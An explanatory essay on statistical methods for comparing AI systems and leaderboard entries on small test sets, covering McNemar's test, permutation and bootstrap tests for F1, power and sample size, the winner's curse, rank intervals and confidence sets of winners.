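If two detectors each have 80% accuracy on the same 100 texts, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.040. The standard error of the gap between them depends on r, the correlation between their results across the texts. It is 0.057 if r is zero, but only 0.032 if r is about 0.7, which is the correlation when exactly one detector is right on ten of the texts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that anyone comparing models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and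 the correlations.

Two systems' results on the same test examples are often strongly correlated. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) compared variants of a program that finds grammatical relations in text. All 40 correlations were positive, and 37 were at least 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, treating the results as independent makes the standard error of the gap 2.24 times too large. In one of Yeh's comparisons, two methods had precisions of 49% and 64%. A test that assumed independence gave a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, while a paired test gave one below 0.04. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculated that, on a public leaderboard of language models, an unpaired test typically needs more than twice as many questions as a paired one (the median ratio over 40 pairs of models was 2.15).

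A paired test could also change the result of Beyer and colleagues' comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a gap of about ten of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts had an unpaired p-value of 0.12. The paired p-value would be 0.002 if Claude also failed on all 18 prompts that o1 got wrong, and about 0.18 if the two models had no failures in common. The difference is significant if they share at least 13 of o1's 18 failures, but the number they share can't be determined from the published totals. Readers can run the paired test themselves when a leaderboard releases each system's answer to every example.

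### McNemar's exact test

The standard paired test for accuracy, or any other score where each example is either right or wrong, is McNemar's test, from 1947. It uses only the discordant examples, those that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Of these, b is the number that only system A gets right, and c is the number that only system B gets right. If the two systems have the same true accuracy, each discordant example is equally likely to favour either, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

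If two systems are tested on 100 examples and 10 are discordant, split 6 to 4, their accuracies differ by 0.02. The chance of four or fewer heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is (1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210) / 1,024 = 0.377, and doubling it gives p = 0.75. Equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about three times out of four. In Python, the whole test is one SciPy call, `binomtest(6, 10, 0.5)`. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) compares a Yiddish language model with Llama the same way.

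A high p-value does not show that the systems are equal. The interval for the gap makes this clearer. With d for the discordant share of the examples, it is

gap ± 1.96 √((d − gap²)/n)

In the example this is 0.02 ± 0.06, so the data are compatible with A being anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better.

| Discordant examples | Most even split with p below 0.05 | Exact p | Accuracy gap on 100 examples |
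|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 0.043 | 0.12 |

The smallest significant result on this test is 6 to 0, meaning one system is right on six examples that the other gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. Any losses would only weaken the evidence, so an accuracy gap of five examples or fewer is never significant, however large the test set. Readers can therefore dismiss many leaderboard gaps from the totals alone, without knowing which examples each system got right. On 100 examples, that includes every accuracy gap up to 0.05.

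The exact test is stricter than its nominal 5% error rate implies. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed its error rate for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and correlation, with up to 100 pairs. When the two proportions were equal, it gave a significant result less than 4% of the time in every combination, and often far less. This strictness also makes it miss more real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. For a 6 to 4 split, this gives 0.754 − 0.205 = 0.549. The mid-p test's error rate never exceeded 5% in any combination, and a 5 to 0 split is significant under it (p = 0.031, against 0.063 for the exact test). Either version is defensible for a competition, provided the organisers choose it before they see the results.

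### Permutation and bootstrap tests for F1

McNemar's test does not work for F1 because discordant examples, those that only one system gets right, do not all affect F1 equally. Correctly flagging a harmful text turns a false negative into a true positive, which raises F1 more than removing a false alarm does. F1 is also not an average over examples, so there is no simple list of differences to test. Two computer-intensive methods avoid these problems.

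The paired permutation test asks how large a gap would arise if it made no difference which system produced which output:

1. Compute the F1 of both systems and the gap between them.
2. For each example, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two systems' outputs on that example.
3. Recompute both F1 scores and the gap.
4. Repeat 10,000 times or more. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction, after adding one to both the count of such shuffles and the total.

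In a paired permutation test, swapping identical outputs changes nothing, so only the examples where the two systems' outputs differ matter. Ten such examples have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, and a program can check them all. Yeh did this for up to 20 differing outputs and used about a million random shuffles beyond that. In *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022) found a method that computes the exact p-value for accuracy on 10,000 sentences in about a tenth of a second. Their extension to F1 has to track four counts and becomes slow at much smaller test sizes, but a leaderboard with 100 examples rarely needs it.

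The detector in the earlier example, with 40 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, has an F1 of 0.800. A rival gives different answers on ten texts, six harmful and four harmless. The first detector gets four of the harmful texts right and the rival gets the other two, while each gets two of the harmless texts right. The rival therefore has 38 true positives, 10 false positives and 12 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.776. Swapping or keeping the two detectors' answers on each of the ten texts gives 1,024 arrangements, of which 582 have an F1 gap of at least 0.024 in either direction, so p = 0.57. McNemar's test on the same texts gives p = 0.75. The F1 test gives a lower value mainly because it ranks the arrangements more finely, so fewer of them tie with the real one. Neither result gives a reason to prefer the first detector.

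The paired bootstrap produces an interval for the gap:

1. Draw 100 examples from the test set at random, with replacement. Keep each example's label and both systems' outputs together.
2. Compute both F1 scores on this resample, and the gap.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gaps. If the interval excludes zero, the gap counts as significant.

Drawing a separate resample for each system is an easy mistake that loses the benefit of pairing. For the two detectors above, the delta method gives a standard error of 0.034 for the gap, compared with 0.064 without pairing. The paired bootstrap interval should therefore run from about −0.04 to 0.09.

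With k discordant examples, the permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/2ᵏ, so five or fewer can never produce a significant result, as with McNemar's test. The permutation test also assumes that the systems are interchangeable on every example, which is stronger than assuming equal F1. A detector that flags freely and one that flags sparingly may have the same true F1 without being interchangeable, and then the test's error rate is only approximately correct.

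The bootstrap avoids that assumption but finds significance too easily when few examples are discordant. Suppose one system wins 4 to 0 on 100 texts. A resample contains none of those four texts with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. More than 97.5% of the resampled gaps are therefore above zero, which makes the difference significant under the bootstrap, even though four fair coin flips all land the same way one time in eight. Kotawala found that the paired bootstrap's error rate was within a percentage point of the intended 5% on simulated test sets of 500 examples. On a hundred examples, the permutation test gives a safer p-value, and the bootstrap is useful mainly for a rough interval.

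### How often the better system wins

A competition has to name a winner even when the gap in scores isn't statistically significant, so it matters how often the better system scores highest. Suppose system A's true accuracy is one percentage point higher than system B's, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples. Then A alone is right on 5.5% of examples and B alone on 4.5%. On a test set of 100 examples, A's expected lead is one example, with a standard error of √10, or about three.

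A finishes ahead in about 56% of such test sets, B in about 32%, and the two tie in the remaining 12%. If the organisers break ties at random, A wins about 62% of the time. Quadrupling the test set raises this to 74%, and using 1,000 examples raises it to 84%. These figures are for two systems; with many teams, the best one has more rivals that could beat it by luck.

Larger gaps are much easier to detect. With the same discordance and a true gap of 0.05, A finishes first in about 94% of 100-example test sets. This is one reason to use a small test set for a competition if the organisers expect entries to differ widely in quality.

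### The sample size for 80% power

A statistical test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when the gap is real. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level, and they calculate how many examples this takes using the paired standard error.

Score each example +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the accuracy gap. If the true gap is δ, the variance of the scores is d − δ², and the standard error of the measured gap is √((d − δ²)/n). A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured gaps scatter around δ in a bell curve, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below δ. So the test has 80% power when that point is exactly at the threshold, that is, when δ = (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors. Solving for n gives

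n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

Detecting a gap of 0.01 at 10% discordance takes 7.85 × 0.0999 / 0.0001, or about 7,800 examples. If each system had its own test set instead, the variance would be the sum of the two systems' variances, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 at 80% accuracy, and each system would need about 25,000 examples. For the two detectors above, the F1 gap has a slightly larger variance per text than the accuracy gap (0.115 against 0.100), so detecting a true F1 difference of 0.01 between such systems would take about 9,000 texts.

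Because the gap enters as a square, halving it quadruples the number of examples. Miller works through a gap of 0.03 with a variance of 1/9 and gets 969 questions, from which he suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. That is a sensible minimum for distinguishing models three points apart. A competition whose leading entries differ by one point would need nine times as many. (Miller's full formula has further terms for the randomness of a model's own answers, which drop out in this example.)

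Organisers often have a fixed test set and want to know how small a gap it can detect. Solving the formula for δ, and dropping δ² because it is small, gives a minimum detectable gap of about 2.80 √(d/n).

| Examples | Better system wins (true gap 0.01, 10% discordant) | Detectable gap, 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | Unpaired, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | none | none | 0.18 | 0.22 |
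| 100 | 62% | none | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 74% | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

"None" appears where the formula gives a gap larger than the discordant share, which is impossible. With 100 examples and 5% discordance, even if A wins every discordant example, it has only a 38% chance of getting the six wins that the exact test requires. The formula is a rough guide in the first two rows, where the normal approximation is weakest.

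The columns show that the smallest gap a test set can detect depends on how often the two systems disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about a test of 200 questions on long videos. Two set-ups differed on 35 of them, split 18 to 17, which makes the detectable gap 8.3 points. That gap would be smaller for set-ups that disagreed less often. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 scenarios per condition, so it reports the power of its comparisons by the number of discordant scenarios, meaning those where the two results differ.

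*PolyRoute* (2026) applies the calculation to its leaderboard of 322 items, with a stricter 1% significance level. The top five trained systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, so the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among them is 2.8. Each language in the benchmark has only about 26 items. Even if two systems disagreed on a quarter of those, their scores could differ by at most 25 points, and the smallest detectable gap would be 34. *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

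Even a test set with thousands of questions can be too small to rank every pair of models reliably. Kotawala compared five language models on four tasks and found that 11 of the 40 pairwise gaps were too small for the task's test set to detect with 80% power. The 11 included all seven gaps of two points or less and none above five points. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 exam-style questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect by the same standard.

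One of those 40 gaps was between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a repeat with the same number of new questions would be significant only about half the time, and reaching 80% power would take twice as many questions. This calculation is useful for planning the next test set, but it adds no evidence about the current result because power computed from an observed gap only restates the p-value, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns and Kotawala accepts.

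Several standard power calculators, including the widely used G*Power, return a sample size per group for an unpaired design. Multiplying that size by 1 − r to correct for pairing gives half the right answer. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of r = 0.3, Kotawala gets 515 examples this way, when the correct number is 1,028.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Organisers don't need to label all 7,800 examples. If two binary classifiers give the same output on a text, they are both right or both wrong, so the text adds nothing to the accuracy gap. Organisers can run both detectors on all 7,800 texts and have people label only the 780 or so on which they disagree. At the $1.84 per item that Souly and colleagues paid for five labellers, this cuts the labelling cost from about $14,400 to $1,400 without making the estimate of the gap less precise.

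The saving depends on unlabelled texts being easy to obtain. This is plausible for a detector that screens a stream of real messages, but not for a benchmark of hand-written requests, where writing each item is much of the work. The method also requires outputs that a program can compare. Two chatbots produce different texts in response to a harmful request, so someone has to judge both to know whether they differ in a way that matters. With more than two classes, two detectors can disagree and both be wrong, so some of the labels don't help compare them. The method also estimates only the difference in accuracy between two systems. Estimating the accuracy of either one still requires labels on a random sample of the texts where they agree.

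Texts on which the detectors disagree are probably harder to label than average, since many will be borderline, so it makes sense to use some of the saved labelling effort to have more people label each one. The labellers should not see which detector flagged the text.

Comparing F1 scores takes more labels, because the denominator of F1 also depends on texts where the systems agree. It is 2TP + FP + FN, which equals the number of texts the detector flagged plus the number that are actually harmful. The first number is known without labels. To find the second, the organisers also need to know how many of the texts flagged by both detectors are harmful and how many harmful texts both detectors missed.

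These counts can decide which system has the higher F1. Suppose A is the same detector as B with a lower cut-off, so that it flags 100 extra texts, of which 40 are harmful. On accuracy B wins the disagreements 60 to 40. On F1, extra flags help whenever the share of them that is correct exceeds half the detector's current F1. If B's F1 is 0.70, then 0.40 is above 0.35 and A scores higher. If B's F1 is 0.90, then 0.40 is below 0.45 and A scores lower. The labels on the disagreements are identical in both cases. (When both detectors flag the same number of texts, the problem disappears, and whichever has more correct flags among the disagreements has the higher F1.)

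Random samples of the texts that both detectors flagged and the texts that both passed can be used to estimate the missing counts. The first sample is usually manageable, but the second is harder when harmful texts are rare. If both detectors pass 5,000 texts and a random 200 of them all turn out harmless, the exact 95% upper limit on the harmful share is still 1.8%, or about 90 missed texts. The F1 interval has to include that uncertainty.

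### Balancing positives and negatives

When harmful texts are rare, most labels in a random sample go to easy harmless texts. For a fixed number of labels, an even split between harmful and harmless texts gives the most precise estimate of balanced accuracy, as long as the detectors do about equally well on both classes. A set of 100 texts with 50 harmful ones then gives as precise an estimate as a set of 278 in which one in ten is harmful.

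More positives also narrow the interval for F1, but balancing the classes changes the score itself. For example, one detector might catch 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 30% of harmless ones, while a more cautious one catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%.

| | F1 with 50% positives | F1 with 10% positives |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 30% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

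The first detector wins narrowly on the balanced set but loses badly at the rate of positives users would encounter. Organisers who balance their test set can reweight the negatives to their real frequency before computing F1. This makes the score estimate the right quantity, but it also magnifies the noise from the few negatives they kept. They can instead rank by balanced accuracy or AUROC, which do not depend on the mix of classes. If organisers used an existing detector to find the extra positives, the test set will lack the kinds of harm that detector misses, and similar systems will look better than they are.

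### Choosing the most informative items

Another way to use fewer examples is to choose ones that represent many others. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, from about 14,000 questions to 100. Using results from models already tested on all the questions, they grouped questions that the same models tended to get right. They kept the question nearest the centre of each group and weighted it by the group's size. Their preferred version first fits an item response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and the abilities it requires. The fitted model can also predict a new system's results on the questions it was not given.

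With 100 questions chosen in this way, the best estimate of a new model's MMLU accuracy was off by 1.9 points on average, whereas a plain random sample of 100 would be off by 3 or 4 points. But the average error is little help in predicting whether two models one point apart will be ranked in the right order, because that depends on whether their errors go in the same direction.

In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models' scores on a full benchmark must be for a subset of its questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They used published results for hundreds of models and chose subsets with tinyBenchmarks and several other methods. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 16 points with 10 questions, 4 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000. Anchor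 Points, the best method for very small subsets, needed a gap of 6 points with 10 questions.

Choosing questions carefully helped most when the subsets were tiny. From about 250 questions upwards, random sampling did about as well. Similar models remained hard to rank. Among 32 models of the same size on MMLU-Pro, 51% of pairs were within five points, too close to rank reliably with subsets of 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank pairs within two points, which made up 21% of all pairs.

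Ordering a pair correctly 80% of the time is a much weaker standard than 80% power. It requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while 80% power requires 2.80. A four-point gap that usually appears in the right order on a 100-question subset would therefore fail a significance test most of the time.

A more basic difficulty for safety leaderboards is that item selection needs a large labelled benchmark and the results of many earlier systems on it. A competition with 100 new examples has neither. The method also relies on new systems failing in the same patterns as old ones. Polo and colleagues caution that the simpler grouping method can be unreliable for a model specialised in one domain, and a detector built on a new principle could also fail in different patterns. Item selection suits a developer who wants to check successive versions of a model with few examples. To decide between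 two close finalists, organisers would do better to label the texts on which the two disagree.

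## Judging a whole ranking and its declared winner

A paired test suits two systems chosen before the scores were known. A competition chooses its winner by score, so the first-place entry has probably benefited from good luck as well as a good method. Separate confidence intervals do not account for this. Even if each team's interval has a 95% chance of containing that team's true score, the winner's interval can miss much more than 5% of the time. It also cannot show whether the winner is the best team, since that depends on how every rival would do on other examples too.

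### The winner's curse

Suppose 50 teams enter detectors that all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and make independent errors. On 100 examples, each score has a standard error of 0.04. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the centre, so the expected top score is 0.80 + 2.25 × 0.04 = 0.89. (Exact binomial probabilities give 0.885.) The top measured score tends to exceed that system's true score because picking the highest score favours systems that were lucky on the test set. This effect is called the winner's curse. On a fresh set of 100 examples, the same winner's expected score would be 0.80.

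For 89 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is 0.81 to 0.94, which excludes the true value of 0.80. Any score of 88 or more has an interval that excludes 0.80. At least one of the 50 teams scores that high in 72% of such competitions, so the winner's 95% interval misses the true value that often.

Real systems tend to fail on the same hard examples, which reduces the winner's curse. If the scores of every pair of teams have correlation r, the only luck that affects who wins is the part a team does not share with the others, which has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √(1 − r).

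| Correlation between teams | Expected top score, 5 teams | 50 teams | 200 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.847 | 0.890 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.878 |
| 0.7 | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.860 |
| 0.9 | 0.815 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured such correlations on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The correlation was about 0.5 between models from different providers and had a median of 0.71 within families of closely related models. At those values, the winner's score among 50 equal teams would still overstate its accuracy by five or six points.

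Providers can test more models than they list on a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents a provider that tested 27 private variants of a model on a public voting platform before releasing one, which entered in second place. Yang and Chen identify the provider as Meta and calculate how such a search affects a significance test against a fixed rival. In their scenarios, trying 27 related variants raises the significance threshold as much as trying 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated the variants are. Outsiders don't know the number of variants or their correlation, so Yang and Chen report how many hidden attempts a published lead could withstand under different assumptions.

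### Correcting the winning score

Scoring the winner again on examples that played no part in choosing it removes the bias, although the new score has sampling noise of its own. When no fresh examples exist, a bootstrap can estimate how much the winner's score is inflated. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use this version, here with their settings for a test of 100 examples:

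1. Draw 63 examples at random, with replacement, and keep all systems' results on each example together.
2. Rank the systems on this resample, and note how far the top one's resample score exceeds its score on the full test set.
3. Repeat several thousand times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(63/100), because a smaller sample is noisier, and subtract the result from the winner's score.

The resamples are smaller than the test set so that the noise is larger relative to any lead. When two systems are truly equal, one still leads by luck, and full-size resamples would make that lead look partly real.

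Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. On Tau2 Retail, which tests customer-service agents on 114 tasks, the correction lowered the leader's score from 84.2% to 82.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the correction was only 0.9 points, but seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than that. To check the method, they picked winners on one half of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before correction and 0.73 after. They warn that the method can overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the noise.

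### Testing the leader against every rival

Suppose five teams take a test of 100 examples and team A comes first with 86 correct answers. McNemar's exact test compares A with each of the other four.

| Team | Correct | Only A right, only rival right | Exact p | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 84 | 6, 4 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| C | 78 | 10, 2 | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| D | 75 | 14, 3 | 0.0127 | 0.0167 |
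| E | 68 | 22, 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0125 |

Tested one at a time, three of the four gaps are significant. But each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so four tests could have nearly a 20% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125. Only E is then significantly worse than A, and D narrowly misses that threshold.

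Holm's correction gives the same protection and yields at least as many significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. E and D pass, but C fails, so the procedure stops there. Both corrections work however strongly the tests are correlated.

With 50 teams, the leader is compared with 49 rivals, so the Bonferroni threshold falls to about 0.001. If all the discordant examples favour the leader, eleven are needed, compared with six for a single test. If 20 examples are discordant, the leader must win 18 of them instead of 15.

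Even this correction is too lenient if the organisers identify A as the leader from the same 100 examples. They have in effect searched all ten pairs of teams for large gaps. Holm's correction over all ten pairs leaves only two findings, that A and B are both better than E. (B alone is right on 23 examples and E alone on 7, for a p-value of 0.0052.)

Choosing the leader on one set of examples and testing it on another avoids the problem. Blum and Hardt (2015) did this in *The Ladder*, using a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. They took the top ten submissions from the public leaderboard, which used 3,600 test cases, and compared the first with each of the other nine on the 8,400 private cases. After a Bonferroni correction, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader. The tenth did not, which is possible because private scores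 need not follow the public order and some pairs of submissions are more alike than others.

### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the places that a system could plausibly hold if the true scores were known. To build one for each team, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, count the rivals that are significantly better and those that are significantly worse. They apply Holm's correction separately to each count, using half of the 5% error rate each time. A team with no significantly better rivals could be first, and in a field of five, a team with two significantly worse rivals can be no lower than third.

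With McNemar's test for the comparisons, the example gives these intervals:

- A: 1 to 3
- B: 1 to 4
- C and D: 1 to 5
- E: 3 to 5

D's interval includes first place, even though A's interval is based on D being worse than A. On D's list, the comparison with A has the smallest p-value, so it is tested against Holm's strictest threshold and narrowly fails. On A's list, the same comparison comes after the one with E, so its threshold is looser and it passes. The 95% guarantee applies to each interval separately, and the intervals need not be consistent with a single ranking.

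A common shortcut is the bootstrap, which resamples the examples, ranks the systems again each time and reports the middle 95% of each system's ranks. It fails when systems are truly tied. Five equal systems share places 1 to 5, so a correct interval for any of them has to include all five, but the bootstrap gives too much weight to the order that arose by chance. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the counting method.

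Xu and colleagues also use their smaller resamples to compute intervals for each system's rank, and they put systems whose intervals all include the same rank into one tier. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders each came first in about 30% of resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26%. The top tier contains 13 of the 173 systems with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals.

### A confidence set of winners

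Often people need to know only which systems could be the best, not the whole ranking. Multiple Comparisons with the Best (MCB) identifies these systems with fewer comparisons. Hsu (1984) developed the intervals in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*. Finner, Tang and colleagues (2020) explain why the method needs so little correction in *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths*.

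For each team, MCB tests the claim that this team is the best. Only one of those claims can be true, so at most one test can wrongly reject a true claim, and the number of teams tested needs no correction. Each test compares the team with all its rivals, and the number of those comparisons does need a correction. The comparisons are one-sided, because the only evidence against a team being the best is that a rival beats it. With 50 teams, each test corrects for 49 one-sided comparisons, while comparing all pairs would require correcting for 1,225. Because MCB tests every team, it does not matter that the organisers have already seen who came first.

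In the five-team example, a team drops out if any of its four rivals beats it with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125:

- A stays, as no rival has a higher score.
- B stays, because it trails A by only 6 discordant examples to 4.
- C stays, since its one-sided p-value against A is 0.019.
- D drops out, with a p-value of 0.006 against A.
- E drops out by a wide margin.

The 95% confidence set of winners is therefore A, B and C. MCB can exclude D, even though D's rank interval included first place, because it uses the whole 5% error allowance to identify the winner.

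C is a borderline case. Its deficit is 2.4 standard errors and the cut-off for four comparisons is about 2.2, so a method based on the normal approximation would exclude it. With only 12 discordant examples, the exact test is safer. The normal approximation also gives Hsu's interval for A, which runs from 5 points behind its best rival to 9 points ahead. This interval may be more useful than the set if a contest only needs a good detector.

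With many teams, a paired bootstrap can give a less strict cut-off than Bonferroni's, because it accounts for the correlations between teams, which Bonferroni ignores. It resamples the examples many times. For each resample, it calculates how many standard errors each rival's lead over the candidate is from its value on the full test set, and records the largest of these deviations. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

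*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applies a paired-bootstrap form of MCB to simulated data modelled on six tasks from Open LLM Leaderboard v2. The best model in each simulation is known, and when the prompts were redrawn, it ranked first in 0% to 58% of draws, depending on the task. The MCB sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but they had to include 8 to 35 models to do so. A simulated voting leaderboard was unstable in the same way.

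The paper compares the 0% to 58% with a nominal 95%, which is a little unfair because naming a winner never carried a 95% guarantee. A low figure may also matter little. If 20 models are within half a point of each other, the declared winner will usually be the wrong one, but a user who picks it loses at most half a point. The large sets are more useful in practice because they show how many models are still candidates for first place.

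The idea extends to the top few places. *csranks* (2024), a package for the statistical language R, can build a set that contains all of the true top three with 95% confidence. The set includes every system whose rank could be third or better, based on confidence intervals that hold for all systems at once. Neuhof and Benjamini caution that the package relies on a normal approximation and does not suit small samples.

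### Leaderboards built on votes

Some leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, rank models by votes instead of by counting correct answers. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, with the probability that model i beats model j given by 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores.

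Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest group of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking model to the rest. Refitting confirmed each change of leader they report, but the search may have missed smaller groups.

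| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

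In five of the seven datasets, removing less than 0.3% of the votes was enough to change which model ranked first. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Both votes were surprise defeats of that version by models ranked 43rd and 45th.

These are worst-case removals, so they do not measure how often chance would change the leader. The percentages depend on dataset size. If two models met 50,000 times, a lead of about 440 votes would be barely significant, and removing 440 of the leader's wins, or 0.9% of all votes, would erase it. With 3,000 votes, erasing a barely significant lead would take 3.6%. A lead may therefore be statistically sound even if removing 0.5% of a very large dataset would erase it, but a lead that depends on two votes out of 57,477 is effectively a tie.

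Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged its 80 carefully written questions. Its smaller size probably explains part of the difference, and it compares only six models. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also found MT-bench more robust. Targeted changes to fewer than 1% of the votes were enough to replace the leader on the major language-model leaderboards the paper examined.

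### Averages over several datasets

Many leaderboards rank systems by their average score over several datasets. With equal weights, the smallest dataset contributes most of the noise. Suppose a detector has 80% accuracy on three datasets of 100, 400 and 2,000 examples. The standard errors are 0.040, 0.020 and 0.009, and the standard error of the average is √(0.040² + 0.020² + 0.009²) / 3 = 0.015. The smallest dataset has 4% of the examples but accounts for 77% of the variance. Yang and Chen found a similar imbalance in a two-part average, where a mathematics test with 9% of the questions produced 91% of the variance.

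That standard error describes how much the average would vary with new examples from the same three datasets. If the claim is that a system is better at detecting harmful text in general, the datasets are also a sample, and there are only three. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting methods, accounts for this kind of sampling by resampling whole tasks, and it reports an interval for the win rate between each pair of models. A model counts as a clear winner if its interval against every rival is entirely above 50%.

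Neuhof and Benjamini predict a model's rank on a new dataset. They first compute its rank interval on each existing dataset, then sort the lower ends and the upper ends separately. For each model in TabArena, a benchmark with 44 prediction models and 51 datasets, they take the 13th-lowest lower end and the 39th-lowest upper end. If a new dataset comes from the same population as the old ones, the model's true rank on it falls within that range at least 45% of the time. This is a weak guarantee, and a stronger one would require wider intervals.

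The results show that an average can hide large differences between datasets. Two of TabArena's best models have identical predicted ranges, but one has wide rank intervals on most datasets, so its place is rarely clear, while the other has a clear place on some datasets and an uncertain one on others. Among MMLU's 57 subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini could sort 15 language models into distinct groups in high-school macroeconomics but could not tell any of them apart in abstract algebra. A system that ranks first on average did best only on that mixture of datasets, with those weights, and may not be the best choice for any single use. Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, raise a similar objection to single rankings based on votes, using about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages.

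### What a noisy ranking can still separate

A ranking can still be informative when its first place is uncertain. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked rival from another provider on the Open LLM Leaderboard were too small to be significant, even before any correction for selection. But neighbours are the hardest pairs to separate. Kotawala looked at all pairs and found that 29 of the 40 gaps were large enough to detect. Xu and colleagues divided the 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified into 15 tiers, although 13 systems share the top tier.

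Small tests can do this too, if the systems differ enough. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom each have 114 tasks and seven models. On Retail, the models form two tiers, with five models in the top one. On Telecom, they form six tiers, and the leader is alone in the top one. Its score is 98.2%, and correcting for the winner's curse lowers it by only 0.2 points.

A measured ranking is more reliable when the teams' abilities are more spread out. If the teams' true scores have a standard deviation of S and each measured score has a standard error of E, the correlation between true and measured scores is roughly √(S² / (S² + E²)), assuming independent errors. With 100 examples and E at 4 points, a varied field with S at 8 points gives a correlation of 0.89, so the measured ranking is a good guide to the teams' relative strength. If the teams are within a few points of each other and S is 2, the correlation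 is only 0.45. Teams often become closer in ability during a competition as weak entries drop out and the remaining teams copy what works, so a test set that is adequate for an early round can be too small for the final.

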